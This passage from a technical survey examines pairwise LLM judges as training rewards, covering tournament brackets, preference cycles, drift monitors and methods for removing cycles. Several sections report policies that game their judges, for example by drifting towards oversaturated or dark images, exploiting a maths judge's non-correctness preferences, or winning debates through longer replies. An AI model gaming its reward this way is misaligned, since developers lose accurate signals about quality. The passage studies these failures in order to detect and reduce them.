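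They also tested a version in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four, again with five values of M. The ten tournament settings beat the round robin by an average of about 0.9 points after the first epoch and 1.2 after the second. This average is a fairer estimate of the lead than the best setting's result, since the round robin had only one run.

Tournaments did better when a different judge model scored the first-epoch models, with all four settings scoring 38.6 to 43.1 against the round robin's 35.5. But the setting with three knockouts, which had led earlier, was now almost the lowest of the four. On a health benchmark, only the setting with two knockouts beat the round robin, by less than a point.

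A knockout also rewards responses differently from a round robin, even when the judge's preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses perfectly. The round robin gives the best response a reward of 1 and the second best 0.86. In a random knockout, the best response always wins three matches, while the second best wins 1.43 on average because it sometimes meets the best early. Repeating the knockout brings the points closer to these averages, but they still favour the best response more heavily than the round robin does. This may help or hurt training.

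### How the draw decides a cycle

In a knockout among A, B and C, two responses meet first and the winner faces the third. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response that sits out the first match always wins. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. The table shows this knockout for the running example, first with a judge that always picks the more likely winner and then with one that gives random verdicts.

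| Sits out the first match | Champion if the favourite always wins | Chance of A, B, C winning with random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 70%, 6%, 24% |
| B | B | 36%, 40%, 24% |
| C | C | 36%, 6%, 58% |

Groups of four or eight have no byes, but an easy opponent has the same effect. With A, B, C and a weak response D, the champion is whichever member of the cycle meets D in the first round. If that is A, then B beats C in the other match and loses to A in the final. A gets two points, B gets one, and C and D get none. After the scores are standardised, C and D both get −0.90, so training penalises them equally, even though C beats A and D loses to everything.

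Repeated shuffles even this out, because A, B and C average one point each over the three possible draws. But in three knockouts, each wins exactly once only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the policy learns to prefer one member of the cycle because of the draw.

ArenaRL seeds its bracket instead of drawing it at random, but the winner still depends on the bracket. Suppose the reference response is A. If the anchor comparisons seed the responses in the order C, A, B, D, then C beats D, A beats B, and C beats A in the final. If A's easy wins over B and D lift its average score above C's, the order is A, C, B, D. Then A beats D, B beats C, and A beats B in the final. The champion depends on how the seeding combines scores, and the reference response also changes as the policy does.

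Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how often their judge's verdicts cycled, so their results don't show whether any of these effects mattered in practice. A round robin already produces every verdict the Kendall–Smith formula needs, so a trainer could plot the number of cyclic triples instead of the flat reward curve without extra judge calls.

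## Do pairwise judges make reward hacking harder or easier?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the judge's reward without improving the answers by the gold preference (the judgement the designers care about). There are good arguments on both sides about whether pairwise judging makes this harder or easier. In experiments on images, policies trained on comparisons showed fewer signs of hacking, but in a small experiment on mathematics, the policy hacked comparisons faster than separate verdicts.

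### Why comparisons may be harder to hack

A scalar reward has no upper limit, but a win rate can't exceed 1. With win rates, a response that benefits from an absurd error in the judge therefore scores no higher than one that reliably wins in the ordinary way.

A comparison also gives the judge more information. A judge that reads a wrong solution on its own may accept it. If the judge also sees a correct solution, the two final answers conflict, and it has a reason to look for the mistake.

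*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point as ArenaRL about pointwise judges, which score responses one at a time. When the scores in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small gaps. Suppose four images get 3.00, 3.01, 3.01 and 3.02. Their advantages are then −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if the scores had been 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the differences of 0.01 come from a slight bias towards dark images, the policy learns to make dark images. The paper calls this an illusory advantage and argues that win rates avoid it because win rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

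This argument is weaker than it looks because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight images perfectly, the top one gets +1.53 whether it is far better than the rest or only slightly darker. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. An image that scores far above seven closely bunched ones gets about +2.65 from normalized raw scores, but still +1.53 from win rates.

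### Why comparisons may be easier to hack

A pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when neither response is better. A pointwise judge can give two wrong solutions zero each, and a group in which every response scores zero produces no update. A pairwise judge comparing the same two solutions will reward the one that is better presented.

When answers are either right or wrong, a pairwise judge often can't use correctness to choose between them. If a policy solves 70% of its problems, at least 58% of the pairs it generates contain two right answers or two wrong ones. (The figure is 0.7² + 0.3² if all problems are equally hard, and higher if they are not.) The judge decides those pairs on style, and a win on style earns the same reward as a win on correctness.

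Cycles can also make a policy appear to improve forever. In the running example, suppose training moves the policy from B to A, then to C, and then back to B. Each new policy beats the previous one, with win rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, yet the last policy is the same as the first. A developer who chained these results together, as the Elo system does, would multiply the odds (9 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 20) and expect the last policy to beat the first 95% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If the developer compared each policy only with the one before it, each further lap would add about 520 Elo points. This can't happen with a fixed scalar reward, because the gains and losses over a lap add up to zero.

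A policy can cycle through three responses without reward hacking. If people's preferences form the same cycle, none of the three steps is a mistake. If the gold preference ranks the responses from best to worst, at least one step in the cycle makes the answers worse even though the judge prefers the new response. The policy never gets worse than the worst response in the cycle, which limits the damage.

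### A judge that cycles and a judge that is consistently wrong

Suppose the policy discovers a fourth response, D, which is false but flattering, and the judge prefers D to each of A, B and C with probability 0.8. This makes D the Condorcet winner. The game that Munos and colleagues define uses the judge's preferences, so the equilibrium policy always answers D. The other objectives also produce a policy that always answers D.

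| Objective | D beats A, B and C 80% of the time | D beats them 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, evenly sampled pairs | Always D | Always A |
| Nash equilibrium | Always D | Always D |
| Self-play on round-robin win rates, small steps | Moves to D | Moves to D |

The right-hand column is less reassuring for pairwise methods. With narrow wins, D's total is 1.65 against 1.75 for A, so a Bradley–Terry reward puts A first, but only by luck, because A owes its total to its easy win over B. The equilibrium does not depend on a Condorcet winner's margins, so the policy always chooses D whether the judge prefers D to each other answer 55% or 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as robustness, but it is a weakness when the judge gets the winners wrong.

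Cycles do a different kind of harm. Suppose the gold order, from best to worst, is C, A, B, and the judge's only mistake is to prefer B to C with probability 0.6. Without that mistake, C would beat both other responses and the equilibrium policy would always answer C. With it, the policy answers C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth of the time each, so an error on a single pair makes the policy sometimes give the worst response. A Bradley–Terry reward ranks A highest with or without the mistake.

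A trainer can count cycles using the judge's verdicts alone. But if the judge always prefers D, no cycle includes D, so the trainer needs gold preferences or some other outside check to find that failure.

### Image models

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. Some runs maximised scores from pointwise models. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. A run that used win rates from a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, showed neither problem.

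That comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues compared every pair of images by UnifiedReward score and trained on the resulting win rates. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, and ImageReward and Aesthetic are automatic quality measures not used in training.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
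|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Sample images show much less darkening with the converted win rates than with the raw scores, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. But on UniGenBench, the conversion contributed only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain from raw scores to the full method. The rest came with the pairwise judge.

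The evidence on hacking comes from the images. The policy trained on raw scores beat the untrained model on both quality measures, so those measures didn't detect the drift toward dark images, and Wang and colleagues report no brightness measurements. Converting scores to win rates can't change where training is heading, because win rates computed from fixed scores never cycle, and the image with the highest score on each prompt also has the highest win rate. The conversion should only slow the drift, unless the KL penalty stops it first.

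In another test, they reversed each pairwise verdict with probability 0.1 during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the pointwise runs. This shows that the method tolerates random noise, not that it resists hacking. Random reversals shrink every margin by a fifth but never change which image usually wins, so they give the policy no consistent error to exploit.

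The reversals create cycles, so this test is the closest these studies come to an experiment on cyclicity. Applied to a perfect ranking, they would make 9% of triples cyclic, or about five triples in a group of eight. But they also make 10% of the verdicts wrong, so the 1.5-point loss can't be attributed to cycles.

*ReinDriveGen* (2026), which presents a model that generates videos of unusual driving scenes, makes a similar comparison after training on five scenarios, including a rollover and a car at double speed, for 200 steps each. The pointwise reward brought little improvement and sometimes produced artefacts that the paper attributes to hacking, while the pairwise reward gave better shapes, textures and lighting. This evidence is visual too. The pairwise reward model was also more accurate on held-out comparisons, so the advantage may come from a better judge.

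Comparisons don't reliably help at the earlier stage of learning a reward either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews studies that trained reward models on pairs or on separate scores, and the results are mixed. On Atari games, for instance, neither approach consistently led to better play.

### A test on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The judge was a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, it read one solution at a time and voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers kept the true answers out of training and used them to measure hacking, as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts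 and the truth. In the baseline this correlation fell steadily, and the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to decline.

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues tried a pairwise reward. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which got a reward of 1, while the other got 0. The researchers expected this to be harder to hack because seeing a correct solution alongside a wrong one might stop the judge from falling for the wrong one. Instead, the policy hacked the pairwise reward faster than a baseline with the same number of judgments. They explain that the pairwise reward trains the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, and that the judge's preferences depend on more than correctness.

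The evidence is thin because they call the experiment preliminary, ran it without a held-out set of problems, report the result as a graph without numbers, and did not analyze in detail what the policy had learned. Still, it is the only one of these experiments that checks a pairwise reward against known right answers, and the result fits the argument about forced choices. Two images for the same prompt usually differ at least a little in quality, so a judge has a real difference to measure, whereas two wrong solutions to an equation are equally wrong. This contrast may be why the image and mathematics results point in opposite directions, though none of the studies described here tested it.

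In the main experiment in the same work, a second copy of the policy criticises the solution and earns whatever share of the votes the solution loses. With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and peak accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers. So criticism of a solution helped where a rival solution didn't. But a contest doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer replies.

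### Separate advantages and a drift monitor

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* aims to stop a policy from exploiting a single weakness in the judge. Its method, GPRL, treats the three planes of its General Preference Model as three dimensions of quality. It normalises a response's results in each plane by that plane's mean and standard deviation, then adds them up.

Normalising each plane separately seems to matter. When the researchers used one mean and one standard deviation for all three planes, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 56.5% to 52.3%, and the average answer length rose from 1,600 to 2,104. Without its own rescaling, a plane with large raw scores can dominate the total, and here the dominant plane probably gave long answers higher scores.

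The theoretical claim is weaker. The researchers prove that GPRL prefers a balanced response to one that exploits a single dimension if the exploiter's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on that one. Any weighted sum has this property. With three equally weighted dimensions, GPRL still reinforces a response that gains 1.2 on one and loses 0.4 on each of the others, because its net gain is 0.4.

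The drift monitor measures how much of the variation between responses comes from each dimension and compares those shares with their values at the start of training. The controller acts when the KL divergence between the two exceeds 0.2. If the shares started equal, that happens when one dimension accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation. The controller then lowers the weight of any dimension whose share has grown, raises the other weights, and strengthens the KL penalty towards the reference policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval over five epochs.

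| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8B | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, both runs peaked at the second epoch and then lost eight or nine points. A preference model that can represent cycles, with separate advantages for each dimension, was therefore not enough to prevent the decline.

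The controller's own contribution is harder to judge. At the end of the third epoch, the runs without it had drifted by only 0.11 (8B) and 0.18 (2B), both below the 0.2 that triggers it, yet the researchers credit it with nearly four points by then. Drift may have passed 0.2 earlier and fallen back. If it didn't, the controller never acted, and the gap comes from something else, such as variation between runs. By the fifth epoch the 8B run had drifted by 0.27, so an effect is more plausible there.

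The researchers also infer hacking from falling scores given by another language-model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, rather than from human preferences. The monitor detects imbalance, not error, so it misses an answer that wins undeservedly on all three dimensions and leaves the shares unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that their normalisation amplifies whatever biases the preference model already has.

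### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Preference models are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, so Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) propose training objectives that use worst-case preference estimates where data are scarce. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, they prove that these objectives resist over-optimisation and derive two practical algorithms from them, P3O and PRPO.

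Suppose the training data contain so few answers like D, the flattering answer, that they are consistent with D having any win rate from 0.35 to 0.95 against A, B and C. The preference model's best guess is 0.8, but a pessimistic trainer uses 0.35, so D no longer beats any of them.

In a game between two policies, this caution can fail if the opponent may answer D. The lowest plausible win rate of A against D is 0.05, far below D's worst case, so a policy that maximises its worst case would choose D. The trainer therefore has to keep the opponent close to responses that the data cover.

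*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle to scalar rewards. The researchers trained policies on an ordinary reward model and on a pessimistic one, each with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy hacked the ordinary reward. Training on the pessimistic reward didn't require the penalty, and it found good policies that the penalty would have ruled out for being too far from the reference model.

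Pessimism only helps where the preference model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. If thousands of comparisons favour longer answers, the model will have low uncertainty about that preference, so pessimistic training will not discount it.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use optimisation to find a judge's errors before another policy exploits them. They look for comparisons in which people clearly favour one response and the judge favours the other. They have no human verdicts during training, so they treat disagreement among several preference models, measured as the variance of their predictions, as a sign of error.

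Two language models then play a leader–follower game like that of Pásztor and colleagues, but neither tries to win the comparison. The follower tries to make the preference models disagree about the pair as much as possible, and the leader tries to give answers on which those models will agree whatever the follower writes. The pairs with the most disagreement become candidates for human labels, which the developers can use to correct the judge.

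Formenti and colleagues tested this in small experiments with a synthetic oracle in place of people. Disagreement was an informative sign of error. On held-out prompts, the trained models produced more pairs with both high disagreement and a verdict opposite to the oracle's than the reference models did.

They describe the link between disagreement and error as heuristic, because the preference models may all agree on a wrong answer. Models trained on the same data are likely to share its biases. If all of them prefer D, the variance is near zero and the search misses it. Pessimism fails in the same case, so neither method corrects a judge that is confidently and consistently wrong.

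### How to detect circling

Playing every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) against every other is the most direct way to see whether a policy is cycling, but none of the studies described here reports such a test. If the policy moved from B to A to C and back to B, the results would look like this, with each cell giving the row's win rate against the column.

| Checkpoint | 1 (answers B) | 2 (answers A) | 3 (answers C) | 4 (answers B) |
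|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answers B) | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 (answers A) | 90% | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 3 (answers C) | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 (answers B) | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |

A training log that compares each checkpoint with the one before it would contain only the 90%, 60% and 60% just below the diagonal. The full table shows that the final checkpoint loses to the second nine times in ten. Comparing every checkpoint with the original model takes fewer comparisons than filling in the full table, but it is less reliable. If the original is weak, every later checkpoint may beat it 95% of the time, so the log looks flat while the policy cycles.

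The judge's own table can't reveal consistent hacking, so the developer also needs gold preferences for at least some of the same pairs.

| Cause | Judge's verdicts on checkpoints | Gold preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Real progress | Later ones beat all earlier ones | Later ones beat earlier ones |
| Circling | Each beats the one before but loses to some earlier ones | No lasting improvement |
| Consistent hacking | Later ones beat all earlier ones | Quality peaks, then falls |

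Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. Judging each pair on 500 prompts in both answer orders takes 45,000 calls, which cost little compared with training. Each win rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the comparison could distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split, but not a 52% one. Gold preferences from people cost far more, so it makes sense to include some tasks with checkable answers, as Kenton and colleagues did.

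The developer should keep the results for each prompt as well as the averages, because different prompts may be at different points in a cycle. If a third of the prompts are at each point of the running example and all move at the same speed, each checkpoint beats the previous one 70% of the time and loses to the one before that 70% of the time. If they move at different speeds, the averages drift towards 50% and no longer show the cycle.

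Such a table would show whether a policy circles, but not whether cycles make hacking worse. Testing that would require varying how cyclic the judge is while keeping everything else fixed, which none of the studies described here does. An experiment could start from a known gold score for each response and give the judge the same scores plus a cyclic term of adjustable strength.

The running example suggests that the gold score may drop suddenly as the cyclic term gets stronger. If the example's score part is the gold score, A gets +0.60, C gets 0 and B gets −0.60. When the cyclic term is weaker than 0.60 in log-odds, A beats both of the others, and the equilibrium policy always answers A. Just above 0.60, the preferences form a cycle, the policy switches almost entirely to C, and the average gold score drops to 0. Strengthening the cyclic term further changes how often the policy gives each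 answer but leaves the average at 0. An experiment that tried only two or three strengths could easily have them all on the same side of the threshold and find no effect.

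## Should cycles be removed from the judge instead?

The methods described so far change the training objective and leave the judge unchanged. Developers can also keep an ordinary objective and remove the cycles from the judge. This takes less work if the cycles are noise. If they come from real conflicts between criteria, removing them imposes a weighting of those criteria that nobody stated.

### What a repair decides

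In the earlier example, the three responses rank ABC on accuracy, BCA on clarity and CAB on brevity. By majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing any one of these verdicts breaks the cycle, but the resulting order depends on which one is reversed.

| Reversed verdict | New order | Criterion with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Accuracy |
| A over B | B, C, A | Clarity |
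| B over C | C, A, B | Brevity |

If the cycle comes from the judge's criteria, reversing any one of the verdicts leaves a single criterion deciding every comparison. If it comes from noise, at least one verdict is wrong, and reversing that verdict makes the judge more accurate.

### Asking the judge again

Averaging over repeated calls is the simplest fix, and it also helps show which kind of cycle the judge has. The table compares the running example with a judge that fits Bradley–Terry (win probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69). For both judges, the verdict on each pair is the majority over the repeated calls.

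| Calls per pair | Cycle in the running example | Cycle with the Bradley–Terry judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 22% |
| 9 | 54% | 12% |
| 99 | 96% | under 0.1% |

Repeating each comparison removes cycles caused by random verdicts and makes cycles in the underlying probabilities easier to detect. It can't correct a mistake the judge makes on every call, and at temperature 0 nearly every call gives the same answer.

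Rewording the question can expose some of those fixed mistakes. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench and had a judge compare 20 models in all 190 pairs for every wording. They counted the cycles of three and four models under each wording, kept the 25 wordings with the fewest cycles in each question category, and ranked the models from samples of those wordings.

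They measured the distance from a ranking based on human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A distance of 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse.

| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Counting wins | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| Wordings with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Fewest cycles, at most two wordings per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

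Wordings with more cycles also tended to give rankings further from the human one, which suggests that many of the cycles are errors. But the last row shows that part of the gain comes from dropping whole questions. When each question was limited to two wordings, the advantage over using all wordings disappeared for GPT-5 and shrank by about half for Prometheus. Dropping questions is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a trainer who dropped prompts this way would stop training the policy on them.

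### Scoring answers separately

Scoring each answer alone and comparing the mean scores rules out cycles. The mean is also more accurate than the judge's single most likely score. Wang and colleagues found that the mean beat the most likely value in 92 of 120 tests, which included judges that read both answers together. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the means picked the right answer in 72% of those ties.

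Some ways of comparing score distributions bring cycles back. In the earlier example (2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C), drawing one score for each answer produces a cycle, and so does comparing the lowest scores with each other, then the middle ones, then the highest. On GPT-4o's separate scores, these two rules were 87.8% and 87.9% accurate, against 88.0% for the mean, so a developer who scores answers separately loses no accuracy by using the mean. Scoring answers separately does mean giving up direct comparison, which worked better for GPT-4o.

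### Reversing as few verdicts as possible

Another way to remove cycles is to reverse as few verdicts as possible. The smallest set of verdicts that must be reversed is called the minimum feedback arc set. Gupta and Kumar applied this method to the verdicts on SummEval and compared the resulting ranking of the eight summarisation systems with the human ranking. Agreement rose from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed the same for the other two judges.

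Eight systems form 28 pairs, and swapping one pair changes this measure (Kendall's τ) by 0.071. The repair therefore moved one pair into the right order for one judge and one pair into the wrong order for another. It could do little more because cycles were rare and the ranking averaged over 30 articles. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to pick out articles for people to check, which seems more useful than removing them.

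### Discarding verdicts with ELSPR

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, clean a judge's training data instead of its verdicts. They started with a strong judge, Qwen2.5-Max, which compared answers from 14 models on AlpacaEval's instructions in both orders. If swapping the order changed the winner, they recorded a tie. Their method then works in three steps:

1. Find the cyclic groups, in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other.
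2. Rank the responses within each group by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as a tie.
3. Keep only the original verdicts that agree with this ranking.

ELSPR kept about 80% of the data and used it to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a clean cycle of three, each response has one win, so all three pairs become ties. The original judge had to name a winner, so none of its verdicts match the ties and all three are removed. ELSPR therefore avoids choosing a criterion in this case, but the new judge learns nothing about how to handle the conflict. In larger groups, the win counts do produce an order.

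The table shows the share of responses in cyclic groups when the judges compared answers from seven other models. Each figure is an average over five sets of instructions.

| Judge | Responses in cyclic groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% |
| Small judge, no training | 81.5% |
| Trained on all the verdicts | 59.9% |
| Trained on a random 80% | 60.1% |
| Trained on the cleaned 80% | 46.7% |

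The random control shows that the improvement comes from which verdicts the researchers removed, not from the smaller dataset. Across all combinations of training and test instructions, the share fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. The paper's headline reduction of 13.8% is this difference in percentage points.

These shares are far higher than the cycle rates reported earlier because they are percentages of responses, while the earlier rates are percentages of triples. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except for one reversed verdict between the top and the bottom, all seven are in one cyclic group, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A single tie can have the same effect. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would put 96% of responses in cyclic groups.

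Removing cycles made the small judge much more consistent, but its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions, a difference of about four questions. The teacher agreed with people 68.9% of the time, despite having many more cycles than the cleaned judge.

### Were the discarded verdicts noise?

The best evidence that they were comes from the conference version, Yu, Liu and colleagues' *ELSPR* (2026). Human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the cleaned data. The model agreed with the humans on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the cleaned data.

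Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Since the annotators agreed only 34.4% of the time, they must have had another option, such as a tie, or more than two of them had to agree. If there were three options, chance agreement would be about 33%, so annotators agreed on the discarded pairs barely more often than chance. That fits the idea that the answers were too close to separate and the judge was guessing.

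Low agreement can also come from real conflict. In the population version of Condorcet's paradox, two people chosen at random agree on any pair only 56% of the time, although each person's preferences are consistent. Low agreement on a pair therefore doesn't show whether people have no preference or opposite ones.

Another reason the 51.2% is hard to interpret is that ELSPR also discards verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. If the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, one of its two verdicts matches the human choice and the other doesn't, so the pair scores exactly 50%. The figure may therefore be low partly because of position bias rather than cycles.

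Yu and colleagues describe both causes of cycles. In the first, the answers differ too little for the judge to notice. In the second, three answers differ in rigour, vividness and richness, and form the same cycle as accuracy, clarity and brevity. The filter treats both cases alike. The researchers could separate them by asking each annotator about the same pairs twice. Annotators who are guessing will contradict themselves, while those with opposite tastes will repeat their answers.

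Even a cycle that persists when the judge is asked repeatedly may come from a fixed bias in the judge rather than a real conflict. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the judge's preferences with human preferences.

### Juries of several judges

Several judges may make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combined eight small models with public weights and fitted one reward per summary to all their probabilities. To give better judges more influence, the researchers assumed that judge k prefers y to y' with probability

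σ((r(y) − r(y')) / d_k)

where r is the shared reward and d_k is larger for judges whose probabilities respond less to differences in quality. The fit estimates d_k along with the rewards and needs no human labels.

On SummEval, the rank correlation with human ratings was 49.4% when all judges counted equally and 50.5% with the estimated weights. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4% alone. The weighting therefore made up for the weak judges, but the jury of eight only matched its best member. A weighted jury may still be useful when developers don't know which judge is best.

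Across the eight judges, the weight 1/d_k correlated more strongly with the share of triples free of cycles (0.90) than with agreement with people (0.72). This is a risk because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never cycles, so it would get a high weight. Qian and colleagues warn that a consistent bias shared by most of the judges will survive in the combined ranking.

### Tournaments for ranking models

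Xu and colleagues reduce the effect of cycles on a leaderboard rather than removing them from the judge. AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline, and when the researchers used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. They therefore compared all pairs of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | With length control |
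|---|---|---|
| One baseline (AlpacaEval) | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Round robin with Bradley–Terry scores | 85.4% | 96.4% |

The tournament produced a small gain. On Kendall's measure, length control plus the tournament scored 86.3%, against 82.1% for length control alone, a difference of 4 pairs of models out of 190. Correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers raised the baseline method's correlation by 13.6 points, about ten times as much as the tournament then added. This consistent bias distorted the leaderboard more than cycles did.

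To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues also proposed a tournament that matches a new model against opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then requires comparing it with 5 opponents instead of all of them, with nearly the same accuracy.

### From leaderboards to training rewards

These repairs don't carry over easily to training. Training rewards responses one prompt at a time, so cycles can't average out as they do on a leaderboard. A policy also changes in response to its rewards, unlike the models on a leaderboard.

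Removing cycles from each training group separately doesn't stop the policy from circling. In the running example, the policy would still circle if a trainer sampled eight responses, reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove any cycles, and rewarded the responses by the new order.

| Copies of A, B, C | Cheapest repair | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | Reverse the one verdict for B over C | C, A, B |
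| 1, 1, 6 | Reverse the one verdict for A over B | B, C, A |
| 1, 6, 1 | Reverse the one verdict for C over A | A, B, C |

Every group now has a consistent ranking, but the top response still moves round the cycle as the policy changes. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores within each group has the same problem, because those scores rank responses by round-robin win rate. A repair can stop the circling only if it ranks each pair the same way in every group, as a fixed score for each response does. Retraining the judge, as ELSPR does, helps only to the extent that it reduces cycles, and half of the responses were still in cyclic groups after that retraining.

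None of the studies described here trains a policy on the same judge before and after such a repair. The closest is the INPO comparison, in which a pairwise judge gave better results than a Bradley–Terry one, but the two judges also differed in accuracy. Researchers could run a better test with the three small judges from the ELSPR experiment, which were trained on all the verdicts, a random 80% and the cleaned 80%. They could train the same policy separately with each judge, then have people compare the results. If the cycles were mostly noise, the policy trained with the cleaned judge should do best. If they were mostly real conflicts, that policy should do no better overall, and its answers may lean towards whichever criterion the cleaning favoured.
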